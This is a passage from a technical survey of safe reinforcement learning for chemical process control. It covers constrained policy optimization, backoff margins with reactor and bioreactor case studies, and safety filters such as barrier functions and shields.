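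Sometimes the Lagrangian penalty never brings violations under control. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tested a Lagrangian method on controllers that choose how long to wait before their next adjustment. On a simulated pendulum, with a budget of 0.01, the best policy saved during training had a violation rate of about 8%. The final policies averaged about 43% and varied greatly between training runs. On another task, balancing a pole on a cart, many runs of the final policies failed early, and the average constraint value used to adjust the penalty did not reveal these failures.

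### What a small sample of batches can miss

The price update uses the average cost of the batches just run, which may be far from the true average. Suppose a policy is over the limit for 100 minutes in one batch out of 1,000 and never in the others, so its true average is 0.1 minutes. If each update uses 50 batches, the chance that none of them contains the violation is

0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

In about 95% of updates, the measured violation time is therefore zero, and the penalty weight falls unless it is already zero. In the remaining updates, the measured violation time is at least two minutes, 20 times the true average. The penalty weight rises only after a rare accident has happened, and then it rises too much.

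Costs in common benchmarks are uneven too, though less so. *Saute RL* (2022) measured them while using Stooke and colleagues' method to train a simulated car to reach goals among hazards. The average cost per episode was about 14, but the cost was at least 48 in the worst 10% of episodes and at least 83 in the worst 1%.

### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimization, or CPO, to keep every policy close to the budget throughout training. They published it in 2017, and researchers still use it as a standard point of comparison. At each update, CPO considers only policies similar to the current one, predicts their rewards and costs from the data already collected, and looks for the best one within the budget:

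maximize the predicted J(π), subject to predicted J_C(π) ≤ d and D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ

Here πₖ is the current policy, and D, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently two policies choose their actions. The policies within δ of πₖ form the *trust region*. The new policy must stay in this region because the predictions rely on states that πₖ visited. A very different policy would take the plant to other states, where the predictions could be badly wrong.

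CPO has no price that carries over from one update to the next. It calculates a new one each time, as part of solving the problem above. Achiam and colleagues proved that if it solves that problem exactly, starting from πₖ, the next policy satisfies

J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action instead of the old one.

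The extra term can be very large. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the bound is the budget plus 140. If each unsafe step counts as 1 before discounting, the discounted total can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, even if the reactor is over its limit at every step, so the bound does not restrict violations at all. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that is guaranteed to stay within the budget, but they expected its steps to be too small for practical use.

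The working version of CPO departs further from the theory because it replaces the objective and constraints with simple approximations, estimated from a limited number of runs. It can therefore produce a policy that exceeds the budget. If no nearby policy appears to meet the budget, CPO takes a *recovery step*, which reduces the cost as fast as possible and ignores the reward. For extra margin, Achiam and colleagues added to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

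In their experiments, CPO did better than the bound might suggest. It kept the average cost close to the limit on simulated robots ranging from a simple point to a humanoid, while a Lagrangian method frequently over- or under-corrected. But CPO still controls only the average, so the cost of its worst episodes can far exceed the limit, as it did in Tetteh and Fleming's tests.

### Setting the budget to zero

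Since costs are never negative, an average cost of zero means that the probability of any violation is zero. Setting d = 0 in an expected-cost limit is therefore mathematically equivalent to imposing an almost-sure limit, but it causes trouble in training.

When the limit on average violations is zero, the update for the Lagrange multiplier λ becomes λ + αJ_C, so λ can rise but never fall. Wagner and colleagues point out that the result then depends heavily on the initial value of λ, because a low value can permit unsafe behavior and a high one can leave the controller permanently overcautious.

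*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from heating and cooling buildings. The discomfort budget was zero, which was unattainable because a run could start with the room already outside the comfort range. In all ten training runs, the adjustable penalty on discomfort rose to its maximum of 100, which was 50 times the largest fixed penalty in the study. The resulting controllers used more energy than those trained with that fixed penalty. A positive budget would have let the adjustable penalty settle, but it would also have replaced the requirement to be comfortable at every step with a limit on total discomfort.

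CPO has a different problem. It takes only recovery steps when it can't find a nearby policy with zero cost. Wagner and colleagues show with a small example that this can keep it from reaching the best safe policy. In a reactor version of their example, the controller first decides whether to start the feed, and then whether to dose carefully or carelessly. Starting the feed and dosing carefully is safe and productive, but a half-trained controller sometimes doses carelessly, so every start has some expected cost. The updates therefore never make it start the feed more often than it did at the beginning of training, even after it has learned to dose more carefully.

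Wagner and colleagues' own algorithm, SB-TRPO (safety-biased trust region policy optimization), demands less of each update. It works out the largest cost reduction available within the trust region, requires only a fraction β of it, and uses the remaining freedom to improve the reward. Suppose the current cost is 8 and the lowest cost of any nearby policy is 4. With β = 0.75, the setting in their main experiments, the next policy may cost at most

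8 − 0.75 × (8 − 4) = 5

For problems with finitely many states and exact updates, the cost provably converges to the lowest achievable value, and the reward to the best value possible at that cost. The practical version uses estimates and approximations, but its theorem assumes exact gradients and shows only that a small enough step is an improvement.

They tested SB-TRPO against ten other algorithms, all with a budget of zero, on seven simulated robot tasks. Each algorithm was trained five times with different random seeds, for 20 million steps each time. The table gives some results for a task in which a robot has to reach goals among many hazards. The reward column gives the average reward over all episodes, counting any episode with a violation as zero.

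| Algorithm | Episodes with no violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 |
| FOCOPS, a relative of CPO | 34% | 2.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 1.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.09 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 |
| C-TRPO, a variant of CPO | 88% | −2.2 |

The safest algorithms did the task very badly. SB-TRPO balanced safety and performance better, but about a third of its episodes still contained a violation, although its training aimed for zero violations. On the three easiest tasks, 98% to 100% of episodes were free of violations, compared with 66% to 79% on the four hardest. Wagner and colleagues suspect that violations give too sparse a signal and that estimates from limited data are too noisy. They recommend adding further safeguards once the controller is in use.

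Relaxing the budget to 15 for the other algorithms did not help much. The controllers for the easier tasks became considerably less safe without earning substantially more reward.

### Limiting the worst step of a run

A limit on the total cost of a run can still allow one very bad step. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) starts from a limit on the expected cost at every step. This requires a separate constraint for each step, and a problem with hundreds of constraints takes too long to solve. The paper's algorithm, SCPO, instead limits the expected value of the highest single-step cost in the run. No step's cost can exceed the highest one, so this also limits the expected cost at every step.

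SCPO calculates the worst cost by tracking the highest cost so far and adding to it only when a step sets a new high. Suppose a reactor is over its limit by 0, 2, 1, 5 and 3 °C at five successive steps. The highest excess so far rises by 0, 2, 0, 3 and 0 °C, which adds up to 5 °C, the worst excess of the run. Because the worst cost is now a sum over steps, SCPO can use much the same method as CPO. Its constraint also includes an allowance for prediction error, so in theory each new policy stays within the limit instead of near it, but the working version again relies on estimates from samples.

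The guarantee is still an average over runs. If one batch in 100 exceeds the limit by 50 °C and the others never exceed it, the expected worst excess is 0.5 °C. A later algorithm, *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), is designed to keep each run within the limit with high probability instead.

Zhao and colleagues limit only average violations because, they argue, nobody can guarantee safety at every step of training without prior knowledge of how the system behaves. For example, if a controller has only run reactor batches at 30 to 40 °C, its data may not show whether the reagent still reacts promptly at 25 °C or accumulates. Dosing at 25 °C would show which happens, but could be unsafe if the reagent accumulates. The missing knowledge has to come from another source, such as a laboratory measurement of the reaction rate.

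### Tests on industrial planning and operations

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated robots, but *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight algorithms, including CPO, FOCOPS and several Lagrangian methods, on nine simulated industrial tasks. The tasks range from scheduling batches in a chemical plant to planning a power grid, and two come in two versions. The limit was an average cost of 25 per episode. The table shows the results over ten test episodes for each trained controller.

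| Task | Algorithms within budget (of 8) | Lowest cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain inventory | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Compressor maintenance | 1 | 20 | 11,676 |
| Compressor maintenance with random failures | 2 | 8 | 11,676 |
| Switching power generators on and off | 5 | 0 | 153 |
| The same, with a transmission network | 5 | 0 | 216 |
| Batteries on a power grid | 6 | 0.02 | 120,440 |
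| Building generators and power lines | 4 | 0 | 689,140 |
| Blending liquids to specification | 0 | 180 | 33,597 |
| Batch scheduling | 0 | 71 | 84 |
| Batch scheduling with a choice of equipment | 0 | 71 | 84 |
| Air separation plant | 0 | 11,748 | 28,864 |

TRPO-Lagrangian, which combines a penalty on violations with a trust region, stayed within the violation limit in seven of the eleven cases, more than any other algorithm. CPO did so in six. Two of the Lagrangian methods that reuse old data did so only in the inventory task. Old data can misrepresent the current policy.

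The tasks that no algorithm solved within budget are the closest to chemical production. Ramanujam and colleagues attribute the difficulty in blending and scheduling partly to abrupt limits, where a small change in an action can start a different sequence of tasks or make a schedule impossible. Violations may also appear long after the decision that caused them. The limits can be met. Given the full mathematical model, conventional optimization software can solve the versions without random events while enforcing every constraint.

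The violation scores include more than dangerous events. In batch scheduling, for example, part of the score comes from proposed actions that the simulator corrected before carrying them out. A low score also doesn't guarantee a useful controller. In the simpler generator task, an algorithm called P3O had no violations, but its operating cost was 2.8 times the lowest possible. TRPO-Lagrangian stayed within the violation budget with an operating cost about 11% above the lowest.

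### Statistical and hard safety

In an October 2025 survey of process engineering, Bloor and colleagues call a limit on an expected value *statistical safety* and a limit that holds at every time step *hard safety*. They also distinguish safety during training from safety after it. They judge that process plants typically need hard safety in both phases, while the standard methods mainly offer statistical safety after training.

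CPO extends statistical safety to the training phase, at least approximately, and SCPO applies it to the worst step. Neither provides hard safety. SB-TRPO is designed to, but did not achieve it on the harder tasks. Training in a simulator avoids harm during training, but the finished controller still has only a statistical guarantee, which applies to the simulated plant.

### Where average limits are appropriate

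For some kinds of harm, it is right to limit the average. Wagner and colleagues consider expected-cost limits suitable for wear and the use of resources, such as a robot's battery charge. An annual cap on a plant's carbon dioxide emissions is similar. If the harm depends only on the total, a clean batch offsets a dirty one, and forbidding every high reading would reduce output without reducing the harm.

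Over many batches, a limit on the average can also control the total quite precisely. Suppose a batch uses 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity for cooling on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and that batches vary independently. A year of 400 batches then uses 40,000 kilowatt-hours on average, with a standard deviation of

20 × √400 = 400

or just 1% of the total. An owner who sets the average budget a few percent below the annual allowance is very unlikely to exceed it. The calculation should leave out discounting, since a kilowatt-hour counts the same in December as in January. It also fails if the batches share a problem, such as a fouled heat exchanger that raises consumption all year.

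The harm must also grow in proportion to the amount. A small leak of toxic gas spread over a year may injure nobody, while the same quantity released in an hour could be fatal. Similarly, a few severe temperature swings may crack a part that would survive thousands of mild ones. An engineer can sometimes correct for this by weighting severe events much more heavily, but training then depends on rare events that a sample of 50 batches will usually miss.

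## Safety margins that make violations improbable

A controller that maximizes production tends to run a plant close to its limits, because a hotter reactor or a faster feed often yields more product. If the peak temperature averages exactly 80 °C and varies symmetrically from batch to batch, half the batches exceed an 80 °C limit. One remedy is to train the controller against a stricter limit, such as 75 °C, so a batch that runs 4 °C hotter than intended peaks at 79 °C instead of 84 °C. The difference between the real limit and the stricter one, here 5 °C, is called the backoff.

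Engineers already used backoffs in model predictive control. In 2020 and 2021, overlapping research teams, mostly in London and Manchester, adapted them for reinforcement learning. The teams aimed to meet joint chance constraints, which limit the share of runs that contain any violation.

### Finding the right margin

If the backoff is too small, too many batches still break the limit. If it is too large, the plant loses production, or no policy can do the task at all. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, look for the smallest sufficient backoff by repeated simulation. In outline, the procedure is:

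1. Train a policy against the real limit.
2. Simulate many batches with that policy, drawing new random conditions for each one.
3. Count the batches that pass the real limit at any step.
4. Enlarge the backoff if there are too many of them, and reduce it if there are fewer than allowed.
5. Train again against the tightened limit, starting from the previous policy, and return to step 2.

Suppose an engineer allows at most 1% of batches to pass 80 °C and simulates 1,000 batches in each round. If the peak temperatures follow a bell curve, the search might go like this:

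| Round | Backoff | Limit in training | Average peak | Standard deviation | Batches over 80 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 °C | 80.0 °C | 79.5 °C | 2.0 °C | 401 |
| 2 | 4.2 °C | 75.8 °C | 75.4 °C | 2.3 °C | 23 |
| 3 | 5.0 °C | 75.0 °C | 74.6 °C | 2.3 °C | 9 |

In the first round, 99% of the peaks are below 84.2 °C, so the engineer tries a backoff of 4.2 °C. With the new policy, 23 batches still exceed the limit because its peaks vary more than the old policy's. A different policy takes the reactor through different states, so the engineer has to retrain and simulate again after every change to the backoff.

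Nine violations in 1,000 batches gives an estimated rate of 0.9%, but the true rate could be above 1%. Petsagkourakis and colleagues therefore calculate a lower confidence bound on the share of batches without a violation, and adjust the backoff until that bound reaches the target. For a 1% limit and 99% confidence, at most two of 1,000 batches may contain a violation. The engineer in the example would need a backoff of about 6.2 °C.

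The 99% confidence applies to one policy tested once. Petsagkourakis and colleagues needed up to 13 rounds, and each round is another chance for a lucky sample to make a bad policy look good. By Boole's inequality, the confidence that none of 13 such tests is misleading may be as low as 87%. Testing the final policy on new runs avoids this problem.

Tests of the method used a simulated bioreactor in which cyanobacteria make phycocyanin, a blue pigment. The controller set the light and the inflow of nitrate, and had to keep the nitrate concentration and the ratio of product to biomass below their limits. In the first study, the simulator used known equations with uncertain parameters, and the target was for 99% of batches to have no violations. With backoffs, all 1,000 test batches met both limits, compared with only 51% without them, and the final product concentration fell by about 2%.

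In the second study, the program had no equations and learned a model from eight simulated batches. The share of batches within both limits rose from 24% to 97%, above the 95% target, but this time the product concentration fell by about 11%.

### Ruling out actions that cause trouble later

The backoff in these studies affects only training, and the trained policy chooses actions without checking them against any limit. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a learned prediction of future violations to rule out actions while the controller runs.

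Pan and colleagues extend Q-learning, a type of reinforcement learning that estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on. An ordinary Q-learning controller picks the action with the highest Q. Pan and colleagues train a second function, G(s, a), to predict the largest violation in the rest of the run. They call G's training targets an "oracle".

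Suppose a reactor with a limit of 420 K reaches 400, 411, 424, 419 and 405 K after five successive actions. The largest excess over the limit from each action onward is 4 K for the first three actions, −1 K for the fourth and −15 K for the fifth. The first action therefore counts as leading to a violation, even though the reactor was only at 400 K right after it. This matters for dosing because the heat can arrive long after the dose.

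To choose an action, the controller solves

maximize Q(s, a), subject to G(s, a) + b ≤ 0

where b is the backoff. With several limits, each has its own G and b. The controller searches for the best action by trying many candidates and heavily penalizing any with a predicted violation. If every candidate has one, it still picks an action, so the rule does not guarantee that a safe action exists.

Although G is called an "oracle", it predicts only roughly the typical worst excess after an action, because training fits it to many simulated runs with different conditions. Some runs will turn out worse, and the backoff has to cover the difference. Pan and colleagues adjust the backoff after training until the share of simulated runs within the limit matches the target.

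### The semi-batch reactor study

Pan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated semi-batch reactor, in which ingredient A turns into B, and B into the product C. The first reaction gives off heat and the second absorbs it. The controller set the feed rate of A and the temperature of the cooling jacket every 24 minutes during a four-hour batch. Its goal was to make as much C as possible while keeping the reactor below 420 K, for safety, and the contents below the vessel's capacity of 800 liters.

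Every batch started at 290 K with 100 liters in the vessel. The randomness came from three model parameters, which varied between batches according to normal distributions. The study does not describe pump failures, sensor faults or sudden changes in the cooling water. It checks the limits only at the controller's time steps, so a short peak between steps would not count.

Pan and colleagues allowed violations in 10% of batches instead of 1% because this reactor was harder to keep within its limits than their other example. They compared the learned controller with nonlinear model predictive control.

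| Controller | Over 420 K | Over 800 liters | Any violation | Product (mol) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | 66% | 6% | 66% | 714 |
| Oracle-assisted Q-learning, no backoff | 41% | 3% | 44% | 680 |
| Oracle-assisted Q-learning with backoff | 9% | 0% | 9% | 532 |

The backoff cut the share of batches with violations from 44% to 9%, but it also reduced the amount of product by about 22%. The learned controller chose an action in about 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for model predictive control (MPC).

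The MPC controller planned as if the three parameters always had their average values, and it had no backoff, so it steered the reactor right up to the limit. The result therefore does not show that reinforcement learning is safer than MPC. A fairer test would give the MPC controller its own backoff. Comparing the learned controller with and without backoff is more informative, because it isolates the effect of the margin.

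The same method did better on the phycocyanin bioreactor. The share of batches with violations fell from 82% to 1%, while the final product concentration fell by only about 2%. Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues tuned the backoff for each limit separately for simplicity, as they explain in *Constrained Q-Learning for Batch Process Optimization*, a shorter paper on the bioreactor. Two limits that each hold in 99% of batches may both hold in only 98%, so a plant that needs a joint guarantee should count the batches that break either one.

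### Margins based on model uncertainty

The methods so far find the backoff by simulating batches and measuring how much the readings vary. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2021) calculates a first value from the model itself. The model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a bell curve instead of a single number. The curve is narrow near the data and wide far from it, so its width indicates how uncertain each prediction is.

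To turn this width into a margin, they use the Cantelli inequality. If a reading has standard deviation σ, the probability that it exceeds its average by δ or more is at most

σ² / (σ² + δ²)

Setting this equal to the permitted probability ι and solving for δ gives the backoff:

δ = σ × √((1 − ι) / ι)

The inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance, which makes it very conservative. With ι = 1%, the backoff is about 10 standard deviations, although 2.3 are enough for a normal distribution. For the 80 °C reactor, with a standard deviation of 2.3 °C, the backoff would be 23 °C instead of 5.4 °C. Mowbray and colleagues allowed a total violation probability of 0.1% and divided it equally among three limits, which makes the calculated backoff about 55 standard deviations.

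Such a margin could stop production, so the method multiplies it by a factor between 0 and 1, tuned in simulation. With a factor below 1, the inequality's guarantee no longer holds. The evidence for the final controller's safety then comes from counting violations in simulated runs, as in the other methods.

The Gaussian process also changes the reward. During training, the program subtracts one penalty when the controller passes the tightened limit and another when it enters states where the model is uncertain. The second penalty discourages the controller from exploiting errors in the model. For example, a model with no data above 70 °C might wrongly predict excellent yields there, and a controller trained without the penalty would learn to operate at those temperatures.

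Mowbray and colleagues tested this on a simulated process in which microalgae produce lutein, a yellow pigment. They fitted the model to 32 simulated batches, trained the controller on it, and then ran the controller on the original equations, with parameters that varied by a few percent. The controller broke no limits in 500 runs. Controllers that planned the whole batch in advance and did not account for uncertainty scored about 9% higher on the production objective, but met all the limits in only 5% to 7% of runs. An MPC controller that also did not account for uncertainty met them in about 15%.

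The 500 clean runs are good evidence that the margin worked in this simulation, but not that the violation rate was below 0.1%. A controller with a violation rate of 0.5% would still have about an 8% chance of completing 500 runs without a violation. Mowbray and colleagues also warn that performance is likely to deteriorate if a batch starts in a state that was poorly represented in training.

### High probability without a model of the process

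Backoff methods need a simulator that is good enough to show how readings vary. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, or ASCPO, builds the margin into the training itself and assumes no knowledge of how the system behaves. Like SCPO, the earlier algorithm that limits the expected worst step of a run, it tracks the highest cost in each run. But it also accounts for how much this worst cost varies:

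average + k × variance ≤ limit

A higher k gives a larger margin. The variance includes differences between starting states and random differences between runs from the same starting state, so a policy that does badly from a few starting states gets a larger margin.

Suppose a reactor's peak temperature averages 410 K, with a standard deviation of 2 K (a variance of 4). If the limit is 420 K and k is 2.5, the policy just qualifies, since 410 + 2.5 × 4 = 420. By the Cantelli inequality, at most 4 / (4 + 10²), or about 3.8%, of runs reach the limit.

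The probability that ASCPO guarantees is

1 − 1 / (k²ψ + 1)

where ψ is the smallest variance that any policy can have. This detail matters because the margin depends on the variance instead of the standard deviation. A policy with an average peak of 419.975 K and a standard deviation of 0.1 K also qualifies with k = 2.5, but if its peaks follow a bell curve, about 40% of its runs pass 420 K, though only by a fraction of a degree. To guarantee 95% for policies as steady as this one, k would have to be about 44. The first policy, with its variance of 4, would then need an average peak about 174 K below the limit.

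ASCPO also has to estimate the average and variance from sample runs, so the guarantee is only as good as those estimates. The paper reports fewer violations than existing methods, but it tested only simulated robots, which can fall over thousands of times without anyone needing to know the laws of their motion in advance. A chemical plant can't fail that many times, so its engineers would again need a simulator.

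### Learning from fewer experiments

Another line of work reduces the number of experiments needed for training. *Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Q-learning for Sample-Efficient Experimentation* (Bloor, Mowbray and colleagues, November 2026) uses a Gaussian process to represent Q directly, without first learning a model of the plant. The method estimates how noisy each observation is and gives noisier ones less influence.

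One of their five benchmarks is the semi-batch reactor that Pan and colleagues used, but with reaction rates that also fluctuate within a batch. When each algorithm had 300 training batches, the new method came closest to the best known results on this reactor. Some deep-learning algorithms eventually did better when given 2,000 batches.

This is progress towards training on real equipment, where every batch costs money, but it does not replace the backoff methods. The new method penalizes violations instead of preventing them, and the paper leaves the handling of constraints to future work. The method's mathematical guarantee concerns the accuracy of the estimated rewards. Other recent work does address the probability of violation, including the bound by Mestres and colleagues that holds throughout a series of policy updates.

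### When the simulator differs from the plant

A backoff tuned in a simulator protects the plant only if the simulated batches vary as real ones do. In the example with the 80 °C limit, the final policy exceeded the limit in about 0.9% of simulated batches. If real peaks have a standard deviation of 3.5 °C instead of 2.3 °C, the rate is about 6%. If a fouled cooling jacket makes every batch 3 °C hotter, the rate is about 15%. Simulating more batches would not reveal either problem, because they would all contain the same mistake.

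Most of the studies above varied the parameters of a model whose equations were correct. In their 2025 survey of process engineering, Bloor and colleagues distinguish this parameter uncertainty from structural uncertainty, where the equations may not represent the plant. For example, if a model omits a second reaction that starts at a higher temperature, no value for the first reaction's rate can make up for the omission.

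A policy can also pass the simulation test without any protection against rare events. Suppose the cooling fails in one batch in 2,000, and every failure leads to a runaway. Even if the simulator includes such failures, 1,000 simulated batches have about a 61% chance of containing none. If one does occur, the tuning procedure counts it as a single violation. With a limit of 1%, the engineer may accept up to ten violations in the sample, so the policy can still pass.

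A learned predictor such as G is usually least accurate in states that rarely occur in training. The controller's search can make these errors worse because it favors actions with high predicted rewards and no predicted violation, including some that look safe only because G's predictions are wrong.

Suppose G is accurate to within 2 °C in ordinary states, but predicts peaks 15 °C too low when the reactor is unusually cold and full of unreacted reagent. A 5 °C backoff covers the ordinary errors but not the large ones. If such cold states occur in one batch in 500, they barely affect the overall violation rate, so tuning won't enlarge the backoff enough to cover them. A controller about to resume dosing at 25 °C, as the Huddersfield operators were, could face this kind of error.

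A Gaussian process helps because its uncertainty grows away from the data. But how quickly it grows depends on how smooth the engineers assume the industrial process is, and a reaction that suddenly speeds up can break that assumption. Collecting enough data everywhere is also rarely practical. The accuracy guarantee in the November 2026 method requires a number of batches that grows at least exponentially with the number of state variables and inputs.

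### Whether a 9% violation rate is acceptable

For a quality limit, the plant's owner can decide by comparing costs. Suppose the 420 K limit in Pan and colleagues' reactor protected only the quality of the product, and that a batch that passed it was worthless. If bad batches contain as much product as good ones, the controller without a backoff makes

680 × (1 − 0.44) ≈ 381 mol

of usable product per batch on average, and the controller with a backoff makes

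532 × (1 − 0.09) ≈ 484 mol

The backoff reduces total production, but it is worth having when a bad batch loses more than about 59% of its value. If a bad batch loses only half its value, the owner does better without the backoff, at about 530 compared with 508. In all these cases, gains from good batches can offset losses from bad ones.

This reasoning fails if passing the limit can burst the vessel. A plant that runs 100 batches a year with a 9% violation rate should expect nine violations a year, and no realistic gain in production would justify that many runaways. If batches are independent, the plant's chance of a year without a violation is less than 1 in 10,000.

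Passing 420 K does not necessarily cause a runaway, and the violation rates do not measure how far the reactor exceeded the limit. A plant could treat 420 K as an operating limit and set a separate, much stricter requirement for the temperature or amount of unreacted reagent at which the cooling can no longer keep up. It could also use a larger backoff, but the first cut in the violation rate, from 44% to 9%, already reduced the amount of product by more than a fifth.

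## Checking each action before it is carried out

Backoffs reduce the share of batches with a violation, but most methods that use them still send every action straight to the plant. For a per-action guarantee, engineers have to control what reaches the plant. They can design the controller so that it cannot send certain actions, or add a component that checks each proposed action and replaces those it cannot certify.

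### Restrictions built into the controller

The simplest restriction is a bound on each input. If a feed pump may deliver at most 2 kg a minute, the software reduces any larger request to 2. A rate limit bounds how much an input may change per step. If a valve is 40% open and may move by at most 5 percentage points per step, a request for 70% becomes 45%. These rules need no model of the plant, and they enforce the limits even if the policy is very bad.

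Engineers can also restrict the form of the control rule, as Brandner and Lucia did with the recipe-based controllers that broke no limits in 50 simulated batches. Their recipe for the polymerization reactor has three phases and 14 adjustable numbers, such as how fast to increase the feed, what temperature to hold, and how much material the vessel should contain before the next phase. At the start of each phase, the learned policy chooses that phase's numbers based on the plant's state. PID loops then control the temperature until the phase ends. The policy makes 14 choices per batch, compared with several hundred for a controller that sets the inputs directly.

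On average, these batches finished more than an hour sooner than batches that used the same recipe with fixed numbers. Brandner and Lucia argue that the method should also be safe, because experts designed the recipe and can approve a range for each number. But the experts may not have considered every situation, and the recipe does not check whether the temperature is about to pass its limit. So far the evidence comes only from simulation.

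As in the cooling plants, such restrictions can guarantee limits on inputs, but limits on temperatures, pressures and levels require a prediction.

### A safety filter for a tank

A safety filter makes such a prediction for each proposed action. If the action is safe, the filter passes it on unchanged. If not, it usually substitutes the closest safe action.

Suppose the level in a tank must stay between 1 and 9 meters. At each step, the controller chooses an inflow u that adds between 0 and 1 meter to the level. The outflow depends on other parts of the plant, and the engineers know only that it removes between 0.2 and 0.6 meters per step. The next level is

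new level = level + u − outflow

The filter has to check the lowest outflow for the upper limit and the highest outflow for the lower limit:

level + u − 0.2 ≤ 9

level + u − 0.6 ≥ 1

If the level is 8.7 meters and the controller proposes an inflow of 0.8, the level could reach 9.3 meters. The filter therefore cuts the inflow to 0.5, which leaves the level between 8.6 and 9.0 meters. The table shows the safe inflows at several levels.

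| Level (m) | Lowest safe inflow | Highest safe inflow |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 5.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 8.7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 9.0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The whole range from 1 to 9 meters is a safe set because a safe inflow exists at every level in it. Below 1.6 meters, the tank needs some inflow, but never more than 0.6, and any inflow from 0.6 to 1 is safe. At 1.6 meters and above, zero inflow is always safe.

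This guarantee depends on the outflow staying within its bounds. At 9 meters, the filter certifies an inflow of 0.2. If the outlet is blocked, the outflow is zero and the level rises to 9.2 meters. At the next step the filter shuts off the inflow, but the level stays above the limit until someone clears the outlet.

The tank is also unusually easy to control, because the controller can stop the inflow at once. Suppose instead that the valve can change the inflow by at most 0.1 per step, and that the inflow is now 1.0. Even if the controller closes the valve as fast as possible, the level may rise by 0.7 meters in the next step, then by 0.6, 0.5 and so on down to 0.1, or 2.8 meters in total. The level must therefore be no higher than 6.2 meters now to be certain to stay within the 9-meter limit. At 7.5 meters, the tank is well within its limits and will remain so after the next step, but the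 controller may no longer be able to prevent an overflow, so a filter for this tank has to check more than one step ahead.

### Four ways to represent the safe set

The safe set can be calculated in advance by working backwards from the forbidden states. For the tank with the slow valve and an inflow of 1.0, levels above 9 meters are forbidden. From levels above 8.3 meters, the controller may be unable to avoid a violation in the next step, and from levels above 7.7 meters it may be unable to avoid one within two steps. Further steps lower the boundary to 7.2, 6.8, 6.5, 6.3 and 6.2 meters, where it stops. The remaining states form the largest possible safe set. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a general method for this kind of calculation, and it can assume the worst possible disturbance at every moment.

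The calculation usually covers a grid of states, so the amount of computation grows very quickly with the number of quantities that describe a state. With 100 grid points per quantity, the slow-valve tank needs 10,000 points, one for each combination of level and inflow. Brandner and Lucia's reactor, with its ten quantities, would need 10²⁰. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) notes that such calculations are often practical only for up to three or four quantities. Once the set has been calculated, though, checking an action is quick.

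A control barrier function avoids the full calculation. It is a function b of the state that is zero or positive inside a safe set and negative outside it. In a simple version, the filter requires

b(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × b(current state)

where α is between 0 and 1. If b starts at zero or above, it can never become negative. For the upper limit of the original tank, b can be 9 minus the level. At 8.7 meters, b is 0.3. With α = 0.5, b must stay at or above 0.15 even at the lowest outflow, so the filter allows an inflow of up to 0.35. With α = 1, it allows 0.5, as before. A smaller α makes the controller slow down earlier as it approaches the limit.

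Finding a suitable b is the difficult part. For the tank with the slow valve, 9 minus the level does not work, because no available action meets the condition when the level is 8.7 meters and the inflow is 1.0. According to Schoellig and colleagues, barrier functions are generally hard to construct for nonlinear systems and usually cover only part of the largest safe set.

Shields use a simplified model with a limited number of states, as Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. A program can check every combination of state and action in such a model and produce a table of permitted actions. For example, engineers could divide the tank's range of levels into eight bands, each 1 meter high. In the top band, the shield has to assume that the level is 9 meters, so it permits inflows only up to 0.2, even at 8.1 meters, where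 any inflow would be safe. Narrower bands make the shield less cautious but the table larger. The guarantee applies to the real plant only if the simplified model includes everything the plant might do.

Predictive safety filters do not calculate the safe set in advance. Instead, at each step they look for a backup plan that starts with the proposed action, or one close to it, and ends somewhere known to be safe:

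minimize the difference between u₀ and the proposed action

subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), all states and actions within their limits, and the last state in S_f

Here x₀ is the current state, u₀ is the action the filter will carry out, and f is a model of the plant. The end set S_f can be small, such as the states around a steady operating point that a simple controller can maintain.

Suppose the slow-valve tank is at 6.0 meters with an inflow of 0.9, and the controller proposes raising the inflow to 1.0. The level would be at most 6.8 meters after the next step, so a one-step check would accept the action. But even if the controller then closed the valve as fast as possible, the level could rise to 9.6 meters. The filter therefore reduces the proposed inflow to 0.925, the highest value at which the controller can still keep the level from exceeding 9.0 meters.

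Model predictive shielding is a simpler variant. Schoellig and colleagues describe it as simulating one fixed backup policy, such as closing the valve as fast as possible, instead of searching for the best plan. This takes less computation, but it can reject an action that a different backup plan would have made safe.

### Why the filter can keep finding a plan

A backup plan would be of little use if following it could bring the plant to a state where the filter has no further plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger give a short argument that this cannot happen if the model is exact and, from every state in the end set, some action keeps the plant in that set. Suppose the filter has found a plan of ten actions, u₀ to u₉, that takes the plant through the states x₁ to x₁₀, with x₁₀ in the end set.

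1. The filter carries out u₀, and the plant moves to x₁.
2. The remaining actions, u₁ to u₉, still lead from x₁ to x₁₀ without breaking a limit.
3. From x₁₀, some permitted action keeps the plant in the end set for one more step.
4. Adding that action to the remaining nine gives a new ten-step plan that meets all the requirements.
5. The same argument applies after every later step.

The controller may propose an unsafe action next time, but the filter will have a safe one to replace it with.

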